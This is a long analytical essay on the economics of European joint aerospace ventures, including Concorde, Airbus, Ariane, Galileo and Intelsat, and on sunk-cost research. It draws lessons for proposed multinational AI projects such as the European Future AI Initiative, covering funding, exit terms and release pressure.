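Airbus expects a successor to the A320 family to enter service in the second half of the 2030s. At an event in Toulouse in March 2025, it presented the technologies it was considering, including long folding wings and engines with large uncovered fan blades. It wants the aircraft to use 20 to 30 per cent less fuel than today's models and plans to decide on a launch around the end of the decade. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had begun early work on a successor to the 737 MAX, though Boeing said it was concentrating on its existing programmes.

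Public money already supports research that could go into Airbus's aircraft. The EU is putting €1.7 billion into Clean Aviation, a joint programme with industry to develop more efficient aircraft and engines. Airbus is a leading member. The disputed €3 billion loan from the European Investment Bank also covers civil aviation research. Unlike launch aid, neither gives governments a levy on later sales, so they have less direct interest in how many aircraft Airbus sells. If European governments offer launch aid for the new aircraft, the 2021 truce with the United States would require them to lend on market terms.

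## Experiments on sunk costs

Psychologists use the term "sunk cost fallacy" for the supposed error of continuing a project because a lot of money has already gone into it. Biologists call it the Concorde fallacy. Experiments suggest that people do make this error, but it's less clear that the British and French governments did with Concorde.

### Where the name came from

The term "Concorde fallacy" comes from an argument about animals. In 1972 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that when two parents raise young together, the one that has invested less is more likely to desert. Richard Dawkins and his student Tamsin Carlisle replied in 1976 that natural selection favours desertion by the parent with more to gain from leaving, regardless of how much each has already invested. They compared Trivers's reasoning to that behind the British government's spending on Concorde.

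Ayton and Arkes (1998), in *Call it Quits*, say that Dawkins and Carlisle also coined the phrase "Concorde fallacy". Coleman and Gross (1991), in *Parental Investment Theory*, credit it to two later papers, by Patrick Weatherhead (1979) and by Dawkins and Jane Brockmann (1980). They refer readers to a 1973 book, *The Concorde Fiasco*, for the story of the aircraft. British cabinet papers were closed for thirty years at the time, so the biologists named the error after Concorde before anyone outside government could check how ministers had reasoned.

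### Theatre tickets and the radar-blank plane

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports ten experiments, one of which used real money. In that experiment, Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets for Ohio University's theatre to the first 60 people who asked for one, charging each person $15, $13 or $8 at random. They left out six people who had bought tickets as couples and counted how many tickets the other 54 used.

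| Price paid | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Once people had their tickets, the price should not have affected how often they went. People who paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets on average than those who got a discount in the first half of the season, but the difference was not significant in the second half. Even the first result is fairly weak, because it is statistically significant only on a test that assumes in advance which group will go more often. Also, people who had saved $7 went about as often as people who had saved $2, although they had less spending to justify. Perhaps any discount made the plays seem less attractive.

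Another experiment resembled Concorde's situation much more closely. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running a company that had put $10 million into an aircraft that ordinary radar could not detect. The project was 90 per cent complete when another company began selling a faster and more economical one, and the students had to decide whether to finish it. Other students had to decide whether to start developing such an aircraft when the competing one was already on sale. Some students read about a company called Acme instead of imagining that they were in charge.

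| Situation | Students who would spend the money |
|---|---|
| Own company, 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Own company, not started, cost $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Own company, not started, cost $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Acme, 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Acme, not started, cost $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to estimate the aircraft's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41 per cent if the aircraft was nearly complete and 34 per cent if the company had not started it. Past spending may therefore make people more optimistic as well as more stubborn, though Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the decision or followed from it.

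These differences are large, but the students did not all face the same future choice. A company that has nearly finished can get a $10 million aircraft by spending only the last $1 million. A company that hasn't started must either pay the full $10 million or settle for a $1 million aircraft. Even an inferior aircraft might earn back the last million, so some of the students who wanted to finish may have been making a reasonable bet. Arkes and Blumer saw no obvious economic reason to finish, but they gave the students no sales forecast.

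Another of Arkes and Blumer's scenarios has a similar weakness. They asked students to imagine they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the more expensive trip. But when the trips were described as a free prize, 44 of 86 students chose the more expensive one. These students had spent nothing, so they may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality. In a third test, only about a third of 181 students chose the more expensive trip, and those who had studied economics did no better than the rest.

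Arkes and Blumer thought people mainly wanted to avoid appearing wasteful. They also drew on prospect theory, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of losing x million dollars is √x. The first million lost then causes 1 unit of pain, but the tenth causes only √10 − √9, or about 0.16. Someone who has already lost a lot may therefore risk another million on a long shot that they would have refused at the start.

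### Responsibility for an earlier failure

People may be especially reluctant to abandon a project they chose themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play executives who divided research money between parts of a company. Some made the first investment themselves, while others took over after another executive had made it. Staw then told them whether it had succeeded or failed and asked them to invest again. Students put the most money into failed investments they had chosen. If the first investment had succeeded, it made no difference who had chosen it. Staw concluded that people were trying to justify their earlier decisions.

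Changes of government allow a rough check of Staw's result against Concorde. Labour, which had not signed the treaty, tried to cancel the aircraft within days of taking office in 1964, as the result would suggest. But the Conservatives, who had signed the treaty, considered withdrawing in June 1964 and again in early 1974. Tony Benn fits the pattern better. He had been responsible for Concorde in the late 1960s and firmly supported it when he took charge again in 1974, though jobs in his constituency also depended on it.

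In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested in a working organisation whether it helps to have one person start a project and another decide whether to continue it. They found that it helped only under some conditions. An election can separate the two decisions in the same way, but the new ministers still inherit the treaty.

### Animals and children

Ayton and Arkes looked at about a dozen reports of animals committing the Concorde fallacy and thought each had another explanation. They developed the argument in a longer academic review in 1999.

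The female digger wasp stocks a burrow with paralysed insects to feed her young. Two wasps sometimes stock the same burrow by mistake and fight over it. Brockmann observed that how long the loser fought depended on how many insects she had brought herself, although the burrow's value depended on the total. Brockmann and Dawkins concluded that a wasp probably can't tell how many insects her rival has brought, so her own contribution is her best guide to what the burrow is worth.

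Coleman and Gross went further and argued that biologists should drop the idea. Suppose one bird incubates four eggs and loses two, while another incubates only two from the start. The first bird has used more energy and can expect to raise fewer young later. Her two remaining eggs are therefore worth more relative to her future broods, so it makes sense for her to defend them harder.

Ayton and Arkes think humans make the sunk-cost error because they learn general rules such as "waste not, want not" and apply them where they don't fit. If so, younger children should be less prone to it. They cite a study by the psychologist Paul Webley, in which imagining that they had lost a fairground ticket affected whether eight-year-olds would buy another, but not whether five-year-olds would. The study is weak support for their explanation, because replacing a lost ticket is not much like continuing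 a failing project.

Later research has also weakened the contrast between humans and other animals. In 2018 Sweis and colleagues found that mice, rats and humans were all sensitive to sunk costs once they had decided to pursue a reward, according to *Sunk cost fallacy*, an entry on a behavioural economics website.

### How general the effect is

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015) combined the results of many earlier studies, separating decisions about using something already bought, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about continuing to fund a project. The sunk-cost effect on use faded with time, as it had in the theatre experiment. Older adults were less prone to the error than younger ones, so experiments on students may exaggerate its effect on ministers.

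Ministers may be prone to the sunk-cost effect even though they spend other people's money, often on projects they inherited. In eight experiments with 6,076 people, *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* found that participants gave weight to past costs even when someone else had incurred them. Results from Arkes and Blumer's Acme scenario also suggest this, though fewer students wanted to finish the aircraft when it was Acme's than when it was their own.

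Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Staw and Hoang found that professional basketball teams gave their most expensive players more time on court and kept them longer, even after allowing for performance and injuries. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions*, Guenzel found that sunk costs affected how readily listed companies sold businesses they had bought. Experienced managers with real money at stake can apparently make the error too, although none of those studied had to negotiate with a treaty partner before stopping.

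### When continuing makes sense

The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argued in 2010 that persisting can be rational even when it looks like a sunk cost error, for reasons that include people's reputation and what they have learned from the work so far.

Past spending can also bring the end of a project closer. Arkes and Blumer accept that someone who has already waited a long time for a bus probably has less time left to wait. Concorde's funders could not rely on this reasoning, because the amount left to spend rose in the first half of 1973.

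It can be worth paying for more information even when a project will probably fail. Suppose a £10 million test has a one in five chance of showing that an aircraft would earn £100 million after another £30 million of work. If the test fails, the government stops. The expected gain is:

0.2 × (100 − 30) − 10 = £4 million

The test is worthwhile even though the project will fail four times out of five, but only if the government is free to stop after a bad result. The Concorde treaty made stopping difficult.

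Reputation is harder to judge because two motives lead to the same decision to continue. A state that abandons one joint project may struggle to find partners for the next, which is a real future loss. A minister may also want to avoid admitting a mistake, which could be sensible for the minister's career but expensive for taxpayers. The minister can describe either motive as keeping the country's word.

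### Concorde in 1964 and 1974

Let P be the money already spent, F the cost of finishing, R the receipts still to come and S the cost of stopping, including any damages. The total cost to the government is:

- if it finishes: P + F − R
- if it stops: P + S

The money already spent is the same whether the project is finished or cancelled, so it doesn't affect which option is cheaper. Finishing is cheaper if the remaining cost, minus the expected revenue, is less than the cost of cancelling. The sunk cost explanation requires ministers to have given weight to past spending anyway.

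In 1964 P was small. Even by June 1966, Britain had spent only about 22 per cent of its expected share of the cost up to certification. S was large because France might sue for damages. Britain had not yet paid any damages and could avoid them by staying in, so it was reasonable to count them as a future cost. Past spending therefore explains very little about the decision to stay in. The students with the radar-blank plane, by contrast, could stop without owing anyone anything.

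The sunk cost explanation is most plausible for July 1974. By then the governments had spent roughly three-quarters of the expected development cost, and they could have stopped together without paying each other damages. But Benn had published figures for five options, so ministers could compare finishing with stopping.

The loss of about £7 million on each aircraft doesn't show whether finishing them was a mistake, because the average cost of building one included work the manufacturers had already done. If they had spent more than £7 million on an aircraft by July 1974, selling it would bring in more than finishing it would cost.

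But both airlines were state-owned, so much of R was public money moving from one account to another. The two countries stood to gain only what passengers would pay above the cost of flying and supporting the aircraft, which turned out to be small. Finishing probably cost more than stopping, unless cancelled contracts and redundancies would have been very expensive.

That still would not prove that Harold Wilson and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing were trying to rescue past spending. They may have been willing to pay extra for jobs or good relations. When they reportedly agreed that they could not honourably cancel, they may also have meant partly that they did not want to look wasteful. But they stopped at 16 aircraft. Leaders determined to justify the spending might have built more and hoped that airlines would come back.

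Once the aircraft were in service, ignoring sunk costs was a reason to keep flying them. Arkes and Blumer give the example of Thomas Edison, who found that he could make 25 per cent more electric lamps for 2 per cent more money. He could therefore gain by selling the extra lamps for less than the average cost of making a lamp. Partner states that had already trained an AI model could gain by running it even if sales would never repay the cost of training. The decision to keep flying Concorde had to take into account the cost of supporting the aircraft as well as the cost of flying it.

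## Comparison with other joint aerospace ventures

People remember Concorde because it failed and Airbus because it succeeded, so a lesson that fits both may not fit joint ventures in general. Three space ventures with more mixed records offer a partial check: the Ariane rockets, the Galileo navigation satellites and Intelsat, an international satellite telephone network.

### Ariane and Arianespace

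The European Space Agency (ESA), an organisation of states separate from the EU, developed the Ariane rockets with its members' money. In 1980 it handed their production, marketing and operation to a private company, Arianespace, whose shareholders came from 12 countries. They included 36 space and electronics firms, 13 banks and the French space agency, CNES, according to ESA's *Arianespace at Europe's Spaceport*. Arianespace later won more than half of the commercial satellite market, though ESA gives no date for that figure.

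The partner states mainly wanted to reach orbit without depending on anyone else, but they did little to guarantee Arianespace's business. During the financial crisis Ifri, a French research institute, pointed out that Europe was the only space power without a clear policy of launching public satellites on its own rockets. The company therefore probably depended more on commercial customers than its foreign rivals did.

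In 2014 ESA aimed for the next rocket, Ariane 6, to cost 40 to 50 per cent less than Ariane 5, according to de Selding in *Can it be possible?* ESA later concluded that the Ariane 6 business plan would not work. At a summit in Seville in November 2023, its members agreed to pay up to €340 million a year towards the 16th to 42nd flights. In return, industry promised to cut its costs by an average of 11 per cent over those 27 launches, de Selding reports in a separate article. Governments had already made commitments covering the first 15 flights, according to Reuters' *France says Ariane 6 accord calls for public aid* (2023).

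This arrangement is almost the reverse of launch aid, because governments pay towards each flight instead of collecting a levy on it. If they pay the full €340 million, the subsidy is about €38 million a flight at nine flights a year and €57 million at six. TecnoAndroid's *Ariane 6, l’ESA congela il Block 3* reports that ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, has put it at €32 million to €38 million at nine flights. It also estimates the price of a launch at €80 million to €100 million and the cost of developing the rocket and its launch site at about €3.6 billion. Spread over 42 flights, development adds €86 million to the public cost of each one.

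Ariane 6 has flown less often than its makers planned. MeteoWeb's *Spazio, ArianeGroup raddoppierà i lanci nel 2026* (2026) reported that it flew four times in 2025, and that in January 2026 ArianeGroup, which builds it, expected seven or eight flights that year and ten in 2027. A turbopump fault has since limited 2026 to six flights, according to SatNews' *Ariane 6 Turbopump Anomaly Delays Launch Cadence* (2026). Including the first flight in 2024, Ariane 6 would have flown 11 times by the end of 2026. The 16th flight, when the Seville terms begin, would then come in 2027 at the earliest, although CNES's *Space Summit* gives the period for those terms as 2026 to 2030.

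Ariane 6 has customers, with about 30 launches under contract in January, 18 of them for Amazon's internet satellites. European taxpayers are therefore probably subsidising an American company, much as the A300 subsidy helped airlines outside Europe in Baldwin and Krugman's model. ESA could reach 12 flights a year in 2029 with a manageable investment, but going further would require harder decisions, according to Aviation Week's *ESA Sees 12 Ariane 6 Launches Doable In ’29*. ESA has shelved a planned upgrade to the rocket.

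Governments have kept paying partly because they have seen what it is like to depend on foreign rockets. Ariane 6 was late, Ariane 5 had retired, Russia's Soyuz was unavailable after the invasion of Ukraine, and a failure had grounded Europe's smaller Vega C. The Space Review reports that ESA and the European Commission reluctantly bought launches from the American company SpaceX, including some for navigation satellites. A state that wants independence may reasonably pay for a rocket that loses money, but this also puts the manufacturer in a strong position to ask for more money.

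### The Galileo concession

Galileo is Europe's satellite navigation system, equivalent to the American GPS. The EU and ESA paid for its development, but they wanted private investors to cover at least two-thirds of the cost of building and launching the full set of 30 satellites. A private consortium would then run the system for 20 years under a concession and earn money from users. If its revenues were high enough, it would also repay some of the public money.

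In 2000 the European Commission said Galileo was attractive enough to need no subsidies after 2007. It estimated the total cost at €3.3 billion, of which the public would pay €1.8 billion, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009). In 2005 the two consortia still bidding proposed to merge. The public negotiators agreed, which left them with a single bidder.

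The merged consortium had eight members, including EADS, then the main owner of Airbus. Its commercial problem was that GPS was already free to use. The negotiators worked from a forecast of more than €9 billion in revenue over 20 years, but investors would not rely on it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2007), the terms under discussion would have given investors a return of between 8 and 19 per cent on their shares, with the public guaranteeing the 8 per cent even if Galileo had no revenue. The EU would also have guaranteed the main loans.

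Investors also refused to take responsibility for the satellites' design, which was ESA's and used new atomic clocks that nobody had tested in space. The two sides could not agree on who would compensate people harmed by a faulty signal, either.

Disagreements over work share also delayed the negotiations. In the second half of 2005, some governments blocked them in a dispute over who would join the consortium and where its facilities would go. A mediator assigned the headquarters to Toulouse, operations to London, control centres to Germany and Italy, and other facilities to Madrid. The auditors attribute €103 million of extra cost to the delay and the agreement that ended it. By 2007 the members were arguing about that agreement too.

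The Commission mainly blamed the consortium for the deadlock, while the auditors said the Commission had prepared the concession badly. For example, they found that it had never estimated what Galileo would cost if the public sector bought it directly. ESA's head, Jean-Jacques Dordain, joked that in such partnerships "each partner expects the other to pay the bill", according to European Sources Online's *Galileo public-private partnership crashes to earth*. Better preparation might have exposed the problem sooner, but it could not have made people pay for a service that GPS provided for free.

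The European Commission's *Galileo at a Cross-Road* (May 2007) compared three ways forward. The figures below are in billions of euros. Net cost allows for expected revenue and discounts future sums at 6 per cent a year.

| Option | Satellites the public would buy | Public budget, 2007–13 | Public commitment to 2030 | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the concession | 8 | 2.4 | 11–12 | 1.8 |
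| Buy part of the system | 18 | 3.0 | 10–11 | 2.2 |
| Buy the whole system | 30 | 3.4 | 9–10 | 1.0 |

Buying everything needed the most money at first but cost the least in the long run. Under the concession, the public would have paid for the consortium's interest and profit while still carrying most of the risk. The Commission was arguing for the option that came out cheapest, and it called the figures approximate. The figures for all three options were also based on about €10 billion of revenue by 2030, which now looks very optimistic.

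The EU's governments ended the negotiations in June 2007 and later that year agreed to pay for the whole system. The auditors put the new cost at €5.6 billion, excluding operation. The Commission's main argument for continuing was that Europe would otherwise depend on satellites controlled by the United States, Russia or China. It also noted, "last but not least", that Europe had already committed €2.5 billion. This was an appeal to sunk costs, although the strategic arguments came first and took up much more of the document.

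The European Commission had always planned to offer Galileo's basic signal for free, but it had intended to charge for a more precise one. It dropped the fee in 2018, partly because rival systems proposed to offer the same thing for free and partly because it feared a fee would discourage companies from developing uses for the signal, according to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/321* (2018). A joint AI project could likewise struggle to charge for its models if a rival gave away models nearly as good.

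### Intelsat's investment shares

Intelsat, which researchers have also suggested as a model for AI, ran the first global system of communications satellites. Eighty-five countries agreed on its permanent structure in 1971, and the treaty came into force in February 1973. Under Intelsat's founding agreement, each state could invest directly or name a telecommunications body to do so. The telephone company BT, for example, represented Britain.

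Each INTELSAT member was meant to contribute a share of the capital equal to its share of the satellites' total use. Under the operating agreement, members later got their capital back, with compensation for its use. This gave them a return whether or not their own firms had built any of the satellites.

The system also weakened the members' interest in profit, because they were paying charges to an organisation they owned. Suppose a member has a share s of both the use and the investment. If total charges are T and total costs are C, and Intelsat returns the difference to its members, the member's net cost is:

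sT − s(T − C) = sC

Suppose Intelsat's charges total $1,000 million and its costs $600 million. A member with a 20 per cent share pays $200 million and gets $80 million back, so its net cost is $120 million. If Intelsat raises its charges to $1,500 million, the member pays $300 million and gets $180 million back, and its net cost is still $120 million. The price matters only when a member's shares of use and investment differ, or when outsiders are paying.

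This worked well while members had few other ways to send international traffic. By the late 1980s private satellite companies were competing with Intelsat, and undersea fibre-optic cables followed. In 2000 the US Congress required Intelsat to privatise, according to *Communication Breakdown?*, a law article. By then Intelsat was competing with private satellite companies from the United States, one of its own partner states.

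Intelsat was profitable when its members voted to privatise it in November 2000. It earned $504 million on revenue of $1.1 billion that year, according to a company statement published by SpaceNews, though part of that profit was members' own money coming back to them. The members said Intelsat needed more flexibility to compete and to meet demand for internet services. In July 2001 they transferred the satellites to a new company, Intelsat Ltd., based in Bermuda. A treaty organisation remained to make sure the company kept serving every country.

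### The five ventures compared

| Venture | Exit terms | Repayment rule | Rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | None for a state leaving alone | Half the sales proceeds each, with no deadline | Ordinary jets; an American supersonic project until 1971 | 14 aircraft in airline service; development cost lost |
| Airbus | A new decision on each aircraft | Mostly a levy on each delivery | Boeing | About half the market; the A320 repaid its British aid, the A380 only part of its German loan |
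| Ariane | Ariane 6 support covers a fixed batch of flights | None for the Ariane 6 subsidy | SpaceX and others | Once over half the commercial market; now subsidised |
| Galileo | No withdrawal from ESA's part of development while overruns stayed below 20% | Planned repayment from high revenues, dropped with the concession | GPS, free to users | A working system, publicly funded and largely free |
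| Intelsat | Each member's stake followed its use | Return of capital, plus compensation | Few at first; later private satellites and cables | Profitable, then privatised |

All five ventures faced rivals that the partner states could not ignore, but competition did not always push the ventures to earn more. It helped turn Intelsat into a private company, but it left Galileo with almost nothing to sell because GPS was free. Concorde continued after its American rival was cancelled.

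The wish for independence helped start Airbus and kept governments paying for Ariane and Galileo when the commercial plans failed. Intelsat fits this pattern less well, since its members shared one system instead of building their own. Concorde, Airbus and Galileo all divided the building work between countries, and all had disputes over the shares. Intelsat divided ownership according to how much each member used the system, which may have given members less to argue about.

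The case for a break point rests mainly on Concorde, and the ESA rule that applied to Galileo shows what such a provision might have done. Concorde's estimated cost had risen by at least 47 per cent after inflation by 1964, so a 20 per cent rule would have allowed the new Labour government to leave lawfully. But exit terms make little difference to a state that wants to stay. The estimate for Galileo's development phase nearly doubled, and its governments chose to spend more.

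Profitable ventures seem to move away from state control, but only Airbus and Intelsat clearly support this. Arianespace was a private company from the start but still came to need public money.

Five cases are too few to show what caused any of these outcomes. If Concorde and Galileo count as commercial failures and the other three as successes, the one venture without exit terms had a 40 per cent chance of being among the failures even if exit terms made no difference. A feature shared by only two of the ventures would have a one in ten chance of matching both failures by luck, and anyone who checks enough features will probably find such a match.

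The ventures are not independent either. EADS was involved in both Airbus and Galileo, Ariane 6 launches Galileo satellites, and Britain and France took part in all five. The table also omits projects that collapsed early, such as the Anglo-French AFVG military aircraft. Records of why governments made particular decisions are therefore better evidence of cause than the table. For instance, the Commission's reasons for dropping the Galileo fee show directly how a free rival changed what a public venture could charge.

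## Proposals for a joint AI project

Like Galileo's planners, anyone proposing a joint AI project has to explain where its money would come from. They also have to say who would own it and how a partner state could leave.

### Selling AI, researching it and copying Intelsat

The Public AI Company that Tan and colleagues want would be the most commercial of the projects now proposed. Each country would put forward a national entity, either a private firm such as France's Mistral or a public laboratory. Together these entities would train the basic models and sell access to them under one brand. Each would then adapt the models to its country's language and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly aircraft from Airbus.

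Governments could help by taking shares in the company or by promising in advance that public services would use its models. They could also give it privileges, such as access to public data, so that it could put public value ahead of short-term profit. But its managers would be free to make commercial decisions "based on customer needs, not political favor". If the best-paying customers wanted something of little public value, the managers would have to choose between profit and public value, and governments that held shares would probably want a say.

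The company would start small, with as few as two laboratories. Tan and colleagues think ten people could build a first product from existing open models in three months, using about $150,000 of computing. The company would have no permanent national quotas. It would have clear milestones, which Concorde lacked, and a plan for an orderly shutdown if it did not deliver. The low starting cost would also make it easier to stop.

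A second plan, from Oxford, is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. It proposes that other countries with strong AI research combine their computing, data and researchers. It identifies a market in industries that will not use AI widely until they can control and rely on it. The partnership would therefore compete on reliability, but it would also aim to reach the frontier and perhaps overtake it, a target set by its rivals.

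In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, proposes a public research institution named after CERN, the European physics laboratory. The institution would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and private partners, and some from licensing technology and renting out computing capacity. Member countries would keep ultimate control. CFG also wants the institution to improve Europe's economic competitiveness "from day one", so it would face early demands for commercial results even though it is a research body.

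Other researchers have proposed copying Intelsat, whose members invested in proportion to their use and had little to gain from charges they paid themselves. But the project could sell its AI models to customers all over the world, and every sale to an outsider would bring the members real income, giving them much the same reason as any other owner to want sales. The members would also struggle to measure their own use if the project let anyone copy its models for free.

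### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. According to the Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory.

Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, reports more of the terms. The states are preparing a consortium under EU law to hold their computing capacity. It will also own shares in the laboratory, a non-profit European company. The partner states will therefore own at least part of the laboratory indirectly, but they can't expect dividends from it. The laboratory will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

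The French president's office values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. This includes €800 million that private partners have promised over five years in a mixture of money, computing time and engineering help. *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, an article in the Polish newspaper Super Express, attributes the whole private contribution to AMD, an American chip-maker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. According to Libnanews, the announcement doesn't give each company's share or the amount of cash the laboratory will receive.

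The seven governments are still studying whether to provide 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night. Private developers were already building clusters of more than 100,000 processors in early 2025, according to CFG. At about $1.50 an hour, the price Tan and colleagues use, the governments' contribution would be worth $750 million over the five years, nearly as much as the private one.

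Much of this time would come from public computers that governments are paying for anyway. In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Warso (2026) criticises the European Commission for announcing large sums for AI that include money it has already committed. Some of EFAI's €1 billion could also be money already committed, but reserving existing computers for one laboratory would still give its researchers computing time they lack. If the €1 billion covers five years, CFG's institution would cost about 50 times as much per year as EFAI.

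EFAI's founders want to practise open science and also to create companies when the research has commercial uses. Libnanews reports that they have not decided how to reconcile these aims or which licences to use for the laboratory's results and models. Open publication would let American and Chinese firms use the same results, while exclusive licences would give the new companies something to sell. Libnanews describes research on models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a joint laboratory for frontier AI models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. That sounds closer to a direct competitor to those suppliers.

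Tan and colleagues warn that a foreign buyer may end up with the benefits of public support. Their example is Silo AI, a Finnish company that had used public supercomputers before AMD bought it. AMD is now a founding partner of EFAI, and Finland is one of the seven states. The same could happen to companies that come out of the new laboratory. *Sovereign Compute* (aicentral, 2026) reports that the Canadian firm Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, one of Europe's best-known AI developers, in April 2026.

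### The earlier Frontier AI Initiative

EFAI resembles the similarly named European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the European Commission intended to launch in the first quarter of 2026, according to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*. It would also be a public-private non-profit, open to other countries, and it would hand over the companies it created once "private capital can take over".

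The plan came out of a wider Franco-German effort to depend less on foreign technology. The two governments announced a summit on the subject in August 2025 and held it in Berlin that November, according to the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025). CADE's *European leaders advance coordinated push for digital sovereignty at Berlin summit* reports that the joint roadmap they presented there included frontier AI.

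EFAI probably grew out of this plan, since it has the same three sponsors, is also a non-profit and also hopes to create companies. But the name has changed from "Frontier" to "Future", four more governments besides Italy have joined, and Libnanews does not mention the earlier initiative. If it is the same project, it launched about nine months late and will start work more than a year after the original launch date.

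### Would state ownership remove commercial pressure?

Private AI developers need revenue and new investment, so they have reason to release models before their rivals do. Governments can fund a project without asking for a return. Such a project, the argument goes, doesn't need sales and has no reason to race, so its managers can hold a model back until they think it is safe. CFG makes a version of this argument for the Frontier AI Initiative, saying that a public-private non-profit would be shielded from pressure to "release or perish".

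Governments kept funding both Concorde and Airbus through years of losses, which partly supports the claim that they will accept poor returns. But the British government became more demanding with experience and set stricter terms for the A320. A joint AI project could likewise begin with grants, and later governments could insist on loans instead.

Governments also wanted sales to keep their factories busy. An AI laboratory would probably face less of this pressure because it employs far fewer people than an aircraft factory.

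The record least supports the claim that a state project has no reason to race. Airbus's managers chose to aim for half the market while the firm was still a partnership of national manufacturers, and Lionel Jospin defended launch aid as a way to beat Boeing. Politicians talk about AI in similar terms. At the summit where EFAI was launched, President Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans could win the race and "we want to win it", according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that two days earlier an EU envoy had said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up.

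Macron was speaking after a meeting with eight large companies, including Airbus and Mistral, so he wasn't only talking about EFAI. His remark doesn't show that anyone has told the laboratory to beat a particular rival. Still, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the same summit that America and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. A government that fears losing access to foreign AI has a reason to hurry even if it never expects to make money.

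The strongest part of the argument is that state funding can keep a project going through long delays. Concorde entered service about six years late. A supersonic aircraft needed more testing than an ordinary one, and officials couldn't have sped this up much. The governments kept paying throughout, whereas a private firm might have run out of money. State ownership therefore seems to protect a project from bankruptcy better than from rivalry.

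Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX after airlines began ordering the A320neo. A joint AI project might similarly lead private developers to spend less time testing their models, even if it tested its own at length.

### The case for sales discipline

Tan and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They think states have funded too many research laboratories whose models hardly anyone uses. Even Mistral's consumer product, Le Chat, had less than 4 per cent of the French market in July 2025, while ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market. On this view, a project that has to find customers will learn early if it is building the wrong thing, while one that answers only to ministers could carry on building it, as happened with Concorde.

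Concorde's funders did get bad news about sales, but the British government had no safe way to act on it. A sales requirement would have done little to help unless the treaty had also let Britain leave if the requirement was not met.

A strict sales test could also have ended Airbus, either when the A300B launched without orders or during the long period of few or no sales after it entered service. A sales test worked better for the A380 because Airbus had other products to rely on by then.

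The test also depends on who the customers are. BOAC's early commitment to Concorde was weak evidence of demand because the government carried the risk. Tan and colleagues' plan for public services to commit to using the company's models could create the same problem. These commitments would help pay for the early work, but a milestone based on sales should count only customers who were free to choose a rival's model.

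EFAI can't rely on sales in its early years, because its founders want it to do research that is too far from the market for most investors. It could instead be judged on whether outside laboratories reproduce its results and whether researchers with other options choose to use its models. Both are harder to count than aircraft orders, and a laboratory's friends could exaggerate them.

### A product that ages in weeks

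Airbus is still delivering A320-family aircraft more than 40 years after it launched the first one. AI models lose their advantage much faster. According to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, the lead in capability changed hands about every seven weeks in 2026.

This makes launch aid, with its levy on each sale, much riskier as a way to fund a model. Suppose a government takes a fixed share of the revenue from one finished model. Rivals keep improving, so the revenue the model could earn in a week halves every h weeks, whether or not the project has released it. If the managers hold it back for d weeks of extra testing, the government loses this share of its total levy:

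share lost = 1 − 2^(−d/h)

The table compares two such models with an airliner that sells at a steady rate for 15 years until a fixed closing date. The figures are illustrative.

| Delay | Airliner | AI model, revenue halves every 26 weeks | AI model, revenue halves every 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.9% | 17% | 31% |
| 13 weeks | 1.7% | 29% | 50% |
| 26 weeks | 3.3% | 50% | 75% |

A seven-week delay could cost a government almost a third of its levy on an AI model, while the same delay to an airliner would make little difference to it. The government and the managers would therefore have a strong financial reason to want the model released quickly. Actual revenue might fall more slowly, because businesses that have built a product around one model may not want to switch.

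Short leads could also reduce the pressure on a project. If the lead changes hands every few weeks, a developer that misses one chance may soon get another, so no single release matters much. This only helps if repayment depends on the project's work as a whole. Governments agreed launch aid separately for each aircraft, and similar contracts for each AI model would make every release date matter.

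Rivals can also copy AI more easily than aircraft. Through distillation, a developer can train a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one. Tan and colleagues think this undermines the business even of firms that keep their models closed. A levy might therefore bring in little money even if the model performed very well.

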